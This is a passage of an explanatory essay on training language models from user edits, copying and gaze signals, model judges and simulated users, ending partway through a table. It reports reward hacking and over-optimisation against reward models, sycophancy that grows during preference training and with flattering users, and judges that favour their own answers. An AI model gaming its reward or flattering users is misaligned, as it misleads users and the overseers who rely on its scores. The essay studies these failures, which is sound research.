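In their experiments, GPT-4 played a user whose taste depended on the kind of document. For example, emails to friends had to be informal and have no closing, while reports to superiors needed a professional greeting and closing. The table shows how many tokens this user changed per document, averaged over 200 documents. Gao and colleagues tried four versions of CIPHER, and the figures are for the best one on each task.

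| | Emails | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 156 | 241 |
| One description for all documents | 123–134 | 290–326 |
| CIPHER | 42 | 165 |
| True description in the prompt | 9 | 33 |

Learning a single description of the user's preferences made summaries worse than learning nothing, probably because a style that suits notes on a Wikipedia page is wrong for a children's story. CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 73% for emails and about a third for summaries. The last row shows how much better a model could do if it were given the user's preferences.

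Three people also edited a small set of summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true description. Gao and colleagues had told them which preference to apply, so this doesn't show whether CIPHER can infer people's own preferences.

### One edit, several explanations

Ana may like short emails in general, or she may be informal only with Sam. She may have written to him an hour earlier, which would make "I hope you are well" sound odd. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that edits are open to "diverse interpretations". Later edits can rule some out. If Ana leaves the same pleasantry in an email to a client, she probably doesn't dislike pleasantries in general. Coactive learning doesn't require a written explanation of the edit, but training on the pair will still change how the model writes other emails, and Ana can't inspect what it has learned.

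The amount of editing is also a poor measure of importance. If the model had given the wrong time, correcting "3" to "2" would have counted as 1 edit, compared with 8 for Ana's changes to the style, even though the wrong time would have mattered far more to Sam.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a model on users' edits to its drafts. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited text, treat the edited text as better than the draft, or learn to predict how much editing an answer will need and penalise those likely to need a lot. Misra and colleagues prove that the best choice depends on the user, the data and the model. Imitation, for instance, can work badly when users only partly fix a draft.

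They therefore train several policies and choose among them while people use the system. The selection rule favours the policy whose drafts have needed the least editing so far, but it also tries policies used less often. On summary and email tasks adapted from Gao and colleagues, again with simulated users, this did better than relying on any one kind of feedback.

Their justification for treating edits as comparisons assumes, roughly, that if B is twice as good an answer as A (twice as probable under the best policy), users are twice as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. This can fail when one edit takes less effort than the other. Suppose a long and a short email are equally good and the model writes them equally often. Users trim 20% of the long ones, because deleting is easy, but expand only 5% of the short ones. The short email then wins 80% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry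 model scores it 1.4 higher than the long one.

### Copying and the meaning of silence

A draft that a user doesn't edit may be perfect, or the user may have given up on it. Copying creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues, as described earlier, distinguish between liking an answer and being ready to act on it by copying. For a single answer, each is either 0 or 1:

copied = liked × acts

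These two hidden variables divide answers into four groups: liked and copied, liked but not copied, disliked by someone who would have copied a good answer, and disliked by someone who wouldn't have. The logs identify only the first group.

Most people just read an answer that gives a quick fact, such as the boiling point of ethanol, but they have to copy code to use it.

| | Quick facts | Code |
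|---|---|---|
| Users who like the answer | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those users who copy it | 5% | 30% |
| Answers copied | 4% | 15% |
| Chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy | 79% | 41% |

Users copy code much more often than factual answers, although they like the factual answers more often. This mismatch matters most when either kind of answer would work. If someone asks how to average a column in a spreadsheet, a policy trained on copying rates may write a script when one sentence would have been better.

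Wang and colleagues' correction, ImplicitRM, trains two models together. One estimates p, the probability that a user likes an answer, and the other estimates a, the probability that a user who likes it will copy it. If the user copied the answer, the correction counts it as liked. If not, it uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the user liked it anyway:

P(liked | not copied) = p(1 − a) / (1 − p·a)

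For the quick facts this is 0.8 × 0.95 / 0.96, or 79%. The correction counts each uncopied fact as 79% of a positive example and 21% of a negative one, instead of as entirely negative. Adding the 4% of answers that users copied to 79% of the other 96% gives 80%, the true share of users who liked them. The same calculation for code gives 50%, which restores the correct order. The correction also updates the estimate of a in a similar way, and then repeats the process.

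The method assumes that users copy only what they like, so it doesn't allow for misclicks or for people who copy a paragraph to show a colleague how bad it is. Users may also soon delete the code they copy, as they often do with accepted suggestions. The method also assumes that users who tend to copy are as likely to like a given answer as users who don't.

### When the estimate of copying is wrong

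Wang and colleagues prove that the correction is unbiased if its estimated probabilities for the four groups are exactly right. This is hard to achieve, because those probabilities depend on how many users liked the answer, which is what the method is meant to estimate.

The copying rate determines only the product of p and a. A rate of 4% fits facts that 80% of users like and 5% of those users copy, but it fits 40% and 10% equally well. Suppose the true values are 80% and 5%, but the estimates start at 40% and 10%. The estimated chance that a user liked an uncopied fact is then 37.5%. Including the copied facts brings the overall estimate back to 40%, so the update doesn't correct it. Facts would then rank below code, as they did in the raw counts. An error of five percentage points in a is enough to cause this, and more logs of the same kind won't fix it.

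In practice, the two models have to fit many answers at once, which may narrow the possibilities. A safer approach would be to ask a random sample of users, including those who didn't copy the answer, whether they liked it. Comparing their replies with the logs would give a direct estimate of a for each kind of answer, if the people who reply resemble those who don't.

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with known labels and hid some of them to imitate users who don't copy. The table shows how much of the variation in the true labels each method explained (R²).

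| Label treated as the user's preference | Uncopied counted as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 12% | 28% | 31% |
| Quality scores from GPT-4 | 15% | 48% | 52% |
| Severity of harm | 55% | 75% | 79% |

ImplicitRM did much better than treating silence as dislike, but only slightly better than the best existing correction. Learning the estimate of *a* also helped. When Wang and colleagues froze it, the figure for severity of harm fell from 79% to 65%.

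They also used the harm data to train two small policies, and the corrected rewards led to safer answers. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, one policy scored 0.93 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, up from 0.84 with the uncorrected reward.

The simulation left out the hardest part of the problem. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the chance of acting depended on whether an answer was good, not on whether it was a fact, a joke or a piece of code, so the datasets don't contain the kind of reversal in the example above. Nobody in the experiment copied anything either, so we don't yet know how well the correction works on real logs.

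### Recording mouse movement and gaze

Even people who don't copy an answer usually look at it. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the way people read an answer reveals how much they like it. Its dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 interactions from 59 crowd workers. Each worker chose Wikipedia topics to learn about, then asked one language model, or two side by side, at least three questions about each topic. About every 0.1 seconds, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate which character of the text they were looking at. Workers had to say which answer they preferred before asking the next question.

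For medium and long answers, workers' mouse and gaze moved closely together because they had to keep the mouse over the text to scroll. The connection was weak for short answers. Workers were more likely to prefer an answer if they had read further into it.

Chang and colleagues then predicted the workers' choices in 695 side-by-side comparisons. They used either a language model trained on the text or a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. They gave the forest the lengths of the question and answers, along with measures such as reading time. They also used the predictions to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. The last column gives the average gain from this training on a ten-point scale, as scored by GPT-4.1 mini.

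| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions | Gain after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, language model | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Text, mouse and gaze, same language model | 59.0% | 0.20 |
| All measures, random forest | 60.7% | not tested |
| 50 best measures, random forest | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| 50 best measures without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| 50 best measures without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |

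The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 best measures using all the comparisons, including those on which they then tested the forest, and this tends to inflate accuracy. The forest that used every measure avoided this problem and reached 60.7%. Adding mouse and gaze data to a language model raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 59.0%. Behaviour therefore seems to improve the prediction by about 4 or 5 percentage points. With 695 comparisons, each accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points either way, so it is unclear whether the mouse or the gaze was more useful.

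The training results are harder to explain, because the most accurate predictor produced a smaller gain than the one without gaze. Training directly on the workers' stated choices gained only 0.11, although the predictors had learned from those same choices. Chang and colleagues suggest that the predictors did better because they also supplied confidence levels, which let training give more weight to clear cases. The training method for the stated choices didn't use confidence. The model with the best result gave answers about 11% shorter than before this training, so longer answers don't explain its gain.

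In a small check with 30 prompts, crowd workers scored one model's answers higher 37% of the time and lower 15% of the time after it was trained on the mouse and gaze predictions. After training with the text-only predictor, answers scored higher 25% of the time and lower 32% of the time. This is encouraging, but the check didn't include the version without gaze, which had the largest gain in the main test.

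### Would it work in an ordinary chatbot?

The signals were much less informative about quality when workers saw one answer at a time, as users of an ordinary chatbot usually do. Chang and colleagues could explain only about 5% of the variation in the scores from 1 to 5 that workers gave single answers. They did better at predicting whether a worker preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 63% correct compared with 52% from the text alone, but this test had only 248 examples.

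The workers also knew they would have to judge each answer, so they had a reason to read it carefully. An ordinary user may stop reading because the first sentence answered the question, or read to the end because the answer is confusing. A reward for reading time could therefore teach a model to put the useful part last. Mouse movement would be less informative on a page where people can scroll without pointing at a particular answer, and phone users usually have no mouse.

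The predictor can score an answer only after someone has read it, because it needs a record of how they read it. To use it in reinforcement learning, a developer would have to either show every new answer to users or train a separate reward model on the predictions.

Chang and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and consent from the workers. They recorded gaze positions but no video, and removed workers' identities before releasing the data. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. The risk seems greater for the mouse, because browsers ask permission before a website can use the camera but not before it records mouse movements. People may object to either, though the returning PRISM participants liked camera tracking least of the methods they rated.

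Edits also raise privacy concerns. Tucker and colleagues say developers should make sure users understand that their edits may be used for personalisation, and note that language models can memorise and leak training data. Ana's correction would teach a model something about her style, but the stored pair would also contain Sam's name and the time of the meeting.

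## Language models in place of annotators: AlpacaFarm and after

Ratings, replies and edits all take people's time. A developer who needs 10,000 comparisons quickly can use a language model to make them instead. The model, which researchers call a judge, receives a prompt, two answers and an instruction to pick the better one. Its choice enters the preference data just as a human rater's would.

A language model judge can simulate human raters in an experiment or replace them in training. Inconsistent ratings are a drawback in training, but a good simulation has to include them because people rate inconsistently.

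### Thirteen simulated annotators

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* so that researchers could compare training methods without paying raters for every trial. They made 13 simulated annotators from three OpenAI models: five used GPT-4, four ChatGPT and four the older Davinci003. The annotators' prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. One GPT-4 annotator was told to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose, so the team made words such as "Neither" less likely in its output.

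AlpacaFarm also flipped a quarter of the choices in its training data at random. This is equivalent to replacing half of the labels with coin tosses, so only the other half had to be paid for. A thousand comparisons cost $6 with the flips and $12 without them, compared with $300 from crowdworkers.

Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, compared with 66% for a fourth crowdworker.

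Dubois and colleagues then ranked 11 systems twice, once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. Some of this agreement was easy to reach, since GPT-4 is clearly better than an untuned 7-billion-parameter model. Among the six systems that the researchers had trained, the correlation was 0.94, with one neighbouring pair swapped.

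### Why the simulation needed noise

The random flips were necessary to reproduce over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which a policy's score keeps rising while people like its answers less. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on human labels, then optimised against them by running reinforcement learning for longer or choosing the best of more answers. People liked the results more at first, then less.

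The pool with flips reproduced this fall, but a single GPT-4 prompt did not, even though it agreed with people about as often as the pool did. With labels from the single prompt, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, but people preferred the answers from reinforcement learning. GPT-4 also graded these results, so any bias it had would have favoured the policy.

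Label noise leaves errors in a reward model trained on only 10,000 pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 answers tends to select one whose score is too high by chance, as happened with the many model variants on Chatbot Arena. If the errors were similar in size for every answer, choosing from more answers would bring smaller gains but would not lower quality. Quality falls only if the errors are larger on some answers, probably unusual ones, so that the very highest scores are mostly due to error.

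Random flips may be only a rough substitute for human error. Flipping 17.5% of labels wasn't enough to produce the fall, and with 25% flipped, the pool was less consistent than people. A label from the pool differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time, compared with 35% for crowdworkers and 10% for the GPT-4 prompt. Human labels may therefore also contain systematic errors that a policy can exploit.

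A simulator that imitates human annotators realistically is a poor source of training labels. Dubois and colleagues trained policies on three kinds of labels and had people compare the policies' answers with those of Davinci003.

| Training labels | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated pool with random flips | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

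Researchers still use models in place of human preference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes its preferences from a "gold-standard" judge, with settings that make the judge's choices nearly deterministic. AlpacaFarm's results suggest that such experiments could miss over-optimisation that noisy human labels would cause.

### Feedback from written principles

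Anthropic had replaced some of its raters before AlpacaFarm. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used human labels for helpfulness but none for harmlessness. A model criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers according to roughly ten principles written by the researchers, who then trained it on the rewritten answers. The trained model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model chose the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers used these choices to train the reward model.

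A list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of private labels, and a developer can change it without hiring anyone. Using principles also corrected a fault in Anthropic's earlier human feedback, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to those trained on human harmlessness labels. However, they were now instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which probably explains some of the new assistant's advantage.

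In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels directly. Their language-model judge gave each answer a probability, such as 60% and 40%, so the reward model could also learn how close a choice was. People preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. With human labels, the figures were 73% and 64%, and the differences were not statistically significant. People rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human ones. The judge was usually much larger than the policy, but when the two were the same size, people still preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time.

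### Model-made preference data in 2025 and 2026

AI feedback has since become the default, Lambert says in *Lecture 7* of a course on training language models. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and an AI label less than one cent. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and nobody has published a study of the best mixture of human and AI labels across all subjects. Some research suggests sending most comparisons to a model and the hard ones to people.

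*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open family of models whose preference data came from other models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists what one set contains: 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model, 10,000 from longer conversations, and 125,000 that needed no judge. In these last pairs, the chosen answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model writes better answers.

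Relying on this assumption improved the model's abilities. When the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to imitate the larger model's answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they used the same answers in DPO, with the small model's answers as the rejected ones, the score rose to 72.9. But Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage. Training only on the large-and-small pairs, which involve no judge, led to more sycophancy than training only on the GPT-judged pairs.

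Many developers now also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. For the wool rug, the rubric might require the answer to recommend a wool-safe cleaner and a test on a hidden corner. The judge checks each item, and the combined result becomes the reward. *RARE* (2026) warns that fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between answers as a policy improves, and that a policy can exploit whatever an incomplete list omits. Some newer methods therefore update the criteria during training.

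### Order of presentation

Judges often favour an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges by showing them each pair in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost unaffected, while Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders only once. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that position matters most when two answers are close in quality.

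Lee and colleagues showed their judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. Suppose rug answer A should lead by 0.5, giving it a 62% chance of winning, but the judge adds 1.0 to the score of whichever answer comes second. A's chance is then 38% when it comes first and 82% when it comes second. The average is 60%, close to the correct figure, but each label takes two judgements. Dubois and colleagues instead chose the order at random, which turns the bias into noise without requiring a second judgement. *DIAL* (2026) adds the order to the Bradley–Terry model, estimates its effect and then calibrates the judges' scores on a small number of human comparisons.

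### Length

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators chose the longer answer 64% of the time, and crowdworkers 62%. Dubois and colleagues measured bias as disagreement with the human majority, so a judge that perfectly copied people's preference for long answers would count as unbiased. A developer who wants better answers rather than typical ratings needs a different standard.

Training made the answers much longer, from an average of 278 characters to 624 with human labels and 863 with simulated ones after 80 steps of reinforcement learning. The simulated labels may not fully explain the difference between the last two figures, because training with them also used a penalty for drifting from the starting model that was one tenth as strong.

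*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found length bias in three of four judges, the exception being Skywork. Two judges can agree with people equally often for different reasons, so a developer should test for length bias separately. One remedy is to pair answers of similar length, and Olmo 3's developers adjusted their pairs to encourage concise answers. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) instead identifies patterns of activity inside the judge that are linked to length and position, and switches them off. Someone could also reverse this technique to strengthen the biases.

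### Text like the judge's own

Judges may favour their own answers or those of closely related models. One explanation, discussed in *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), is that a judge may favour text it can easily predict, which usually includes its own.

Raw scores can exaggerate or hide this effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own work 0.86 points higher than other models' work, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. A model that writes better answers should score them higher, and the apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences in quality.

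The effect did appear in a different check. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each judge gave its own medical answer with the ranks the other judges gave that answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the others did, and the two GPT judges did so most. This doesn't have to be favouritism, because a model that is wrong about a drug dose will write the wrong dose and then approve it.

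*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing whether a judge prefers its own wrong answer more often than an equally wrong answer from a similar model. In training, the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than the policy. This reduces favouritism, but models from different families can still make the same mistakes.

### Blind spots that judges share

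If the judge and the policy make the same mistake, the judge will reward it. The risk is greatest when the policy judges itself, as in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025). That method still improved performance on hard medical questions, probably because a rubric gave the model information it would not have produced itself.

Asking the same judge many times and taking the majority answer removes its noise but not its bias, so it can make the judge wrong more often. In the earlier rug example, a judge that shares the raters' bias towards length would pick the better answer, A, 38% of the time with a single reading, but less than 1% of the time with the majority of 101 independent readings.

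Changing the prompt adds little variety. In AlpacaFarm, most of the variation between annotators came from the underlying model. Using different models helps more, but less than the number of judges suggests. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The table compares other panels on 400 pairs with trusted labels. "Frontier" here means GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models.

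| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time, hardly better than one of them alone. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 98% of the time. Adding the small models made the frontier panel's errors more independent, but the full panel of eleven was still less accurate than the three strong judges.

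*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine judges from seven model families. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas judges with independent errors would all be wrong on fewer than one. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

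Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that judges share. For training, I would add feedback that doesn't depend on a model's rating, such as the result of running the code or checking a quotation against its source.

### When a model is the better annotator

Model judges are cheap, and a developer can repeat a judgement years later with the same model and prompt. They can also process a long answer without fatigue. Dubois and colleagues expected crowdworkers to spend no more than about a minute on each pair, which is too little to check a long report or program. People can struggle even with more time, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' annotators did with long revised answers. But a judge may still miss errors after processing the whole answer, and judges in the same study overlooked repairs.

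The evidence favours model labels over human ones most clearly when the standard can be written down and raters tend to apply it badly, as with harmless but evasive answers. For summaries and helpful dialogue, Lee and colleagues found model and human labels equally good. In AlpacaFarm, crowdworkers' labels produced the better policy, though GPT-4 is now an old judge. Newer judges are much stronger, but their accuracy varies between test sets. GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 92% in the table above, but only 71% on a separate set of safety comparisons.

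Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI data is "low-noise, high-bias". This suggests using human annotators where a model judge's bias is unknown, and the model where its bias has been measured and is small. However, human labels are "low-bias" only as a record of what people choose, and people favour long answers, as model judges do.

### The average rater and a particular user

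A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Suppose 75% of users prefer the short answer to the rug question. Two users picked at random make the same choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A judge that always picks the short answer agrees with a random user 75% of the time and with the majority every time, but it is wrong about the 25% who prefer the long one.

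For this reason, a high agreement rate does not show that a judge can represent a particular user, or even the range of users. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested whether judges can represent the range. They compared the spread of 32 models' votes with the spread of people's votes on sentence tasks like Kohli's. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% across three labels, a perfect panel of models would split the same way.

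The 32 models matched the human spread only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would. Adding any number of similar models would raise the equivalent number of people only from 2.3 to 2.4 on one task and from 3.8 to 4.0 on another. In smaller panels, replacing one or two strong models with weaker but less similar ones improved both the match and the accuracy.

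## Language models playing individual users

Developers of a personalised assistant need to know what a particular person would prefer, which a panel of judges cannot tell them. The usual shortcut is persona prompting, which means describing the person to a general-purpose model and instructing it to play them. Kirk and colleagues tested this by repeating their PRISM-X experiment with simulated participants, which let them compare each simulated judgement with a human one.

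OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated each participant, using instructions that contained the person's demographic details, their description of how an AI system should behave, and their account of their values. In the judging version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations from one round and ranked the four models. In the conversing version, it received the same topic instruction as the person, talked to all four models for the same number of turns, and ranked them. The comparison covers 1,855 rounds from 497 participants.

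### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Kirk and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts pairs. Four models form six pairs. If C is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / 6

Suppose a participant ranks four models in the order individual, pooled, generic, prompted, and GPT-4o ranks them in the order pooled, individual, prompted, generic. The two rankings differ on the order of individual and pooled and of generic and prompted, but match on the other four pairs, so Kendall's τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random ones average 0.

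| | GPT-4o judging | GPT-4o conversing | The person's own ratings | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's favourite model found | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
| Average τ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Pairs in the same order, out of six | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3 |

GPT-4o did much better at predicting the group. Kirk and colleagues combined all the human rankings into one score per language model, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings, and did the same for the simulated rankings. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 for the judging version and 0.98 for the conversing version.

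A simulator can reproduce a group's overall preferences without learning anything about its members. The human results imply that people put the individual model first in about 33% of rounds, the pooled model in 31%, the generic one in 20% and the prompted one in 16%. A simulator that ignored each person's profile and picked a favourite at random in those proportions would reproduce these shares almost exactly over many rounds. But it would match a given person's favourite only 27% of the time (0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16²).

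Always guessing the individual model would identify a person's favourite about 33% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o did in the conversing version. The conversing simulation was therefore no better at finding a person's favourite than a guess based on the models' overall popularity. The judging version was better than that guess, though perhaps because the transcripts included the person's own messages, which can show whether an answer pleased them.

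The 68.8% is a fair standard for the judging version but a strict one for the conversing version, because participants rated and ranked the same four conversations, whereas GPT-4o held new ones, usually on a different topic. A person who repeated the round on a different topic might also choose a different favourite. But even when Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o the participant's real opening message, it identified the participant's favourite only about 32% of the time.

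The group result is also limited because the correlation rests on only four models, which differed enough that their broad order was easy to recover. The judging version reversed the top two, placing the pooled model above the individual one. A developer using it to decide whether individual tuning was worthwhile would have reached the opposite conclusion from the human experiment.

### How simulated users differ from people

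GPT-4o's rankings depended heavily on the order in which the models appeared, although it was told to ignore the order. In the conversing version it ranked the first model best in 44.9% of rounds and the last in 7.2%. In the judging version the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%, while people chose the first model 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues had randomised the order, so the bias mostly cancelled out in the group's scores, but it remained in the individual predictions. A person's favourite appeared last in about a quarter of rounds. Because the conversing version picked the last model in only 7.2% of rounds, it could identify at most 29% of those favourites.

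GPT-4o and the participants were about equally biased towards longer, more specific and more sycophantic conversations. Replacing people with simulated users would therefore not remove the reward for flattery.

The simulated users also wrote differently. GPT-5.4 scored the messages of both groups from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.18 | 3.41 |
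| Treating the assistant as a companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Sharing personal beliefs and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating phrases from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |

GPT-4o had instructions to be casual and stay within 50 words, but its messages were still polished and wordy. It tended to choose familiar debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, and events too recent for GPT-4o's training data. Simulated users resembled one another far more than people did, most of all in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people varied most.

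These differences changed how the assistants behaved. Their answers were 0.41 points more sycophantic on average with simulated users than with people. Within a conversation, however, each extra point of flattery from a real user was associated with 0.15 points more sycophancy in the assistant's next answer, the escalation described earlier. Each extra point from a simulated user was associated with 0.08 points less. A developer who used these simulations to check for such escalation would miss it.

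GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues say their results describe a common but simple method rather than the best available. Newer models have some of the same faults. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers in a test of customer-service agents. On a 100-point index of behaviour, task outcomes and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated customers were too cooperative and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. GPT-5.1's overall ratings of the agent were too high by 18% of the scale. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

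One explanation is "assistant bias", in which models trained to be helpful continue to act that way when prompted to play the user. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the user's role from the assistant's. Shifting the activity towards the user's role made the writing more lifelike, but it also exaggerated the behaviour the prompt asked for, by 17.9 percentage points on average. This shift may therefore make simulated users more human in general but less distinct from one another.

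A simulator's own knowledge can also override the opinions it is supposed to express. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares people's replies in WildChat with simulated replies to the same conversations. Real users pushed back more when the assistant challenged an opinion they had stated. One GPT simulator's pushback increased far less, and it tended to repeat its request instead. It objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, and sometimes corrected the opinion it was meant to defend. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators behaved more like real users.

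### HumanLM: predicting a state of mind before a reply

Researchers have tried to make simulators more faithful by training them on what people really wrote. Plain imitation tends to reproduce surface habits. A model may learn that someone uses many emojis and still get their opinion wrong. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, instead train a model to predict what lies behind a reply. Their method works as follows:

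1. A language model summarises up to 20 of a person's earlier posts as a profile.
2. HumanLM, an 8-billion-parameter model, receives the profile and something new to react to, such as a news report.
3. It writes several guesses about one of six aspects of the person's reaction: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions or way of communicating. A guess about emotion might be "empathy towards victims".
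4. A judge model compares the guesses with the reply that the person actually wrote and scores each from 0 to 1.
5. In other training examples, HumanLM reasons about these aspects and then writes a full reply. The judge scores how well its main points match those of the real one.
6. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring guesses and replies more likely.

Scoring the aspects separately shows the model what to correct, because a reply that gets only the stance wrong can earn the same overall score as one that gets only the emotion wrong.

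Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, personal advice, political discussion, emails and conversations with chatbots. Its score for matching the real replies was on average 16.3% higher than that of the best alternative. The scores were still low, averaging 13.2 out of 100, compared with 9.5 for the same model before training. On conversations with chatbots, HumanLM scored 6.1 and the best alternative 5.8. Those conversations came from WildChat, which lacks precise user identifiers, so HumanLM had no user profiles for them.

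They also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post and then compare their own reply with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's reply the most similar to their own in 41.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. Wu and colleagues give two figures, 55.9% and 68.6%, for the share of people who found HumanLM's reply mostly or almost the same as their own, but only 55.9% corresponds to a whole number of the 111 participants.

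These gains may not carry over to other settings. Zhou and colleagues included a version of HumanLM in their customer-service test, where it scored 46.9, the lowest result in their main comparison. Playing an airline customer is very different from commenting on a stranger's family quarrel, so the score is better evidence of HumanLM's range than of its accuracy on Reddit.

### Turing rewards: replies that could have come from the user

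A person could answer the same message in many ways, so a simulated reply can be realistic without matching the real one. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore reward the simulator for replies that a judge cannot distinguish from the person's own. The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if an evaluator cannot tell its answers from a human's.

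Their simulator, another 8-billion-parameter model, first learns to imitate real replies, along with reasoning that a language model wrote to explain them. It then receives some of a user's past conversations, a short persona based on them and an unfinished conversation, and writes four possible next messages. A much larger model reads the user's history and compares each message with the real one, in random order. It gives a score s from 1, if the real message seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

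reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4, meaning the judge cannot tell the simulator from the human, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so the simulator gets no extra reward for messages that seem much more human than the real one. Wang and colleagues had seen this kind of reward hacking in early experiments. They also penalise messages that are much longer or shorter than the real one.

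One simulator was trained on conversations from the original PRISM study and another on Reddit discussions. In a test of both, 360 people read a user's history and guessed which of two messages, one real and one simulated, that user had written. The table shows how often they chose the simulated message, with margins of error of about 5 or 6 points. The similarity reward is adapted from HumanLM but leaves out the separate guesses about states of mind.

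| Training | PRISM conversations | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
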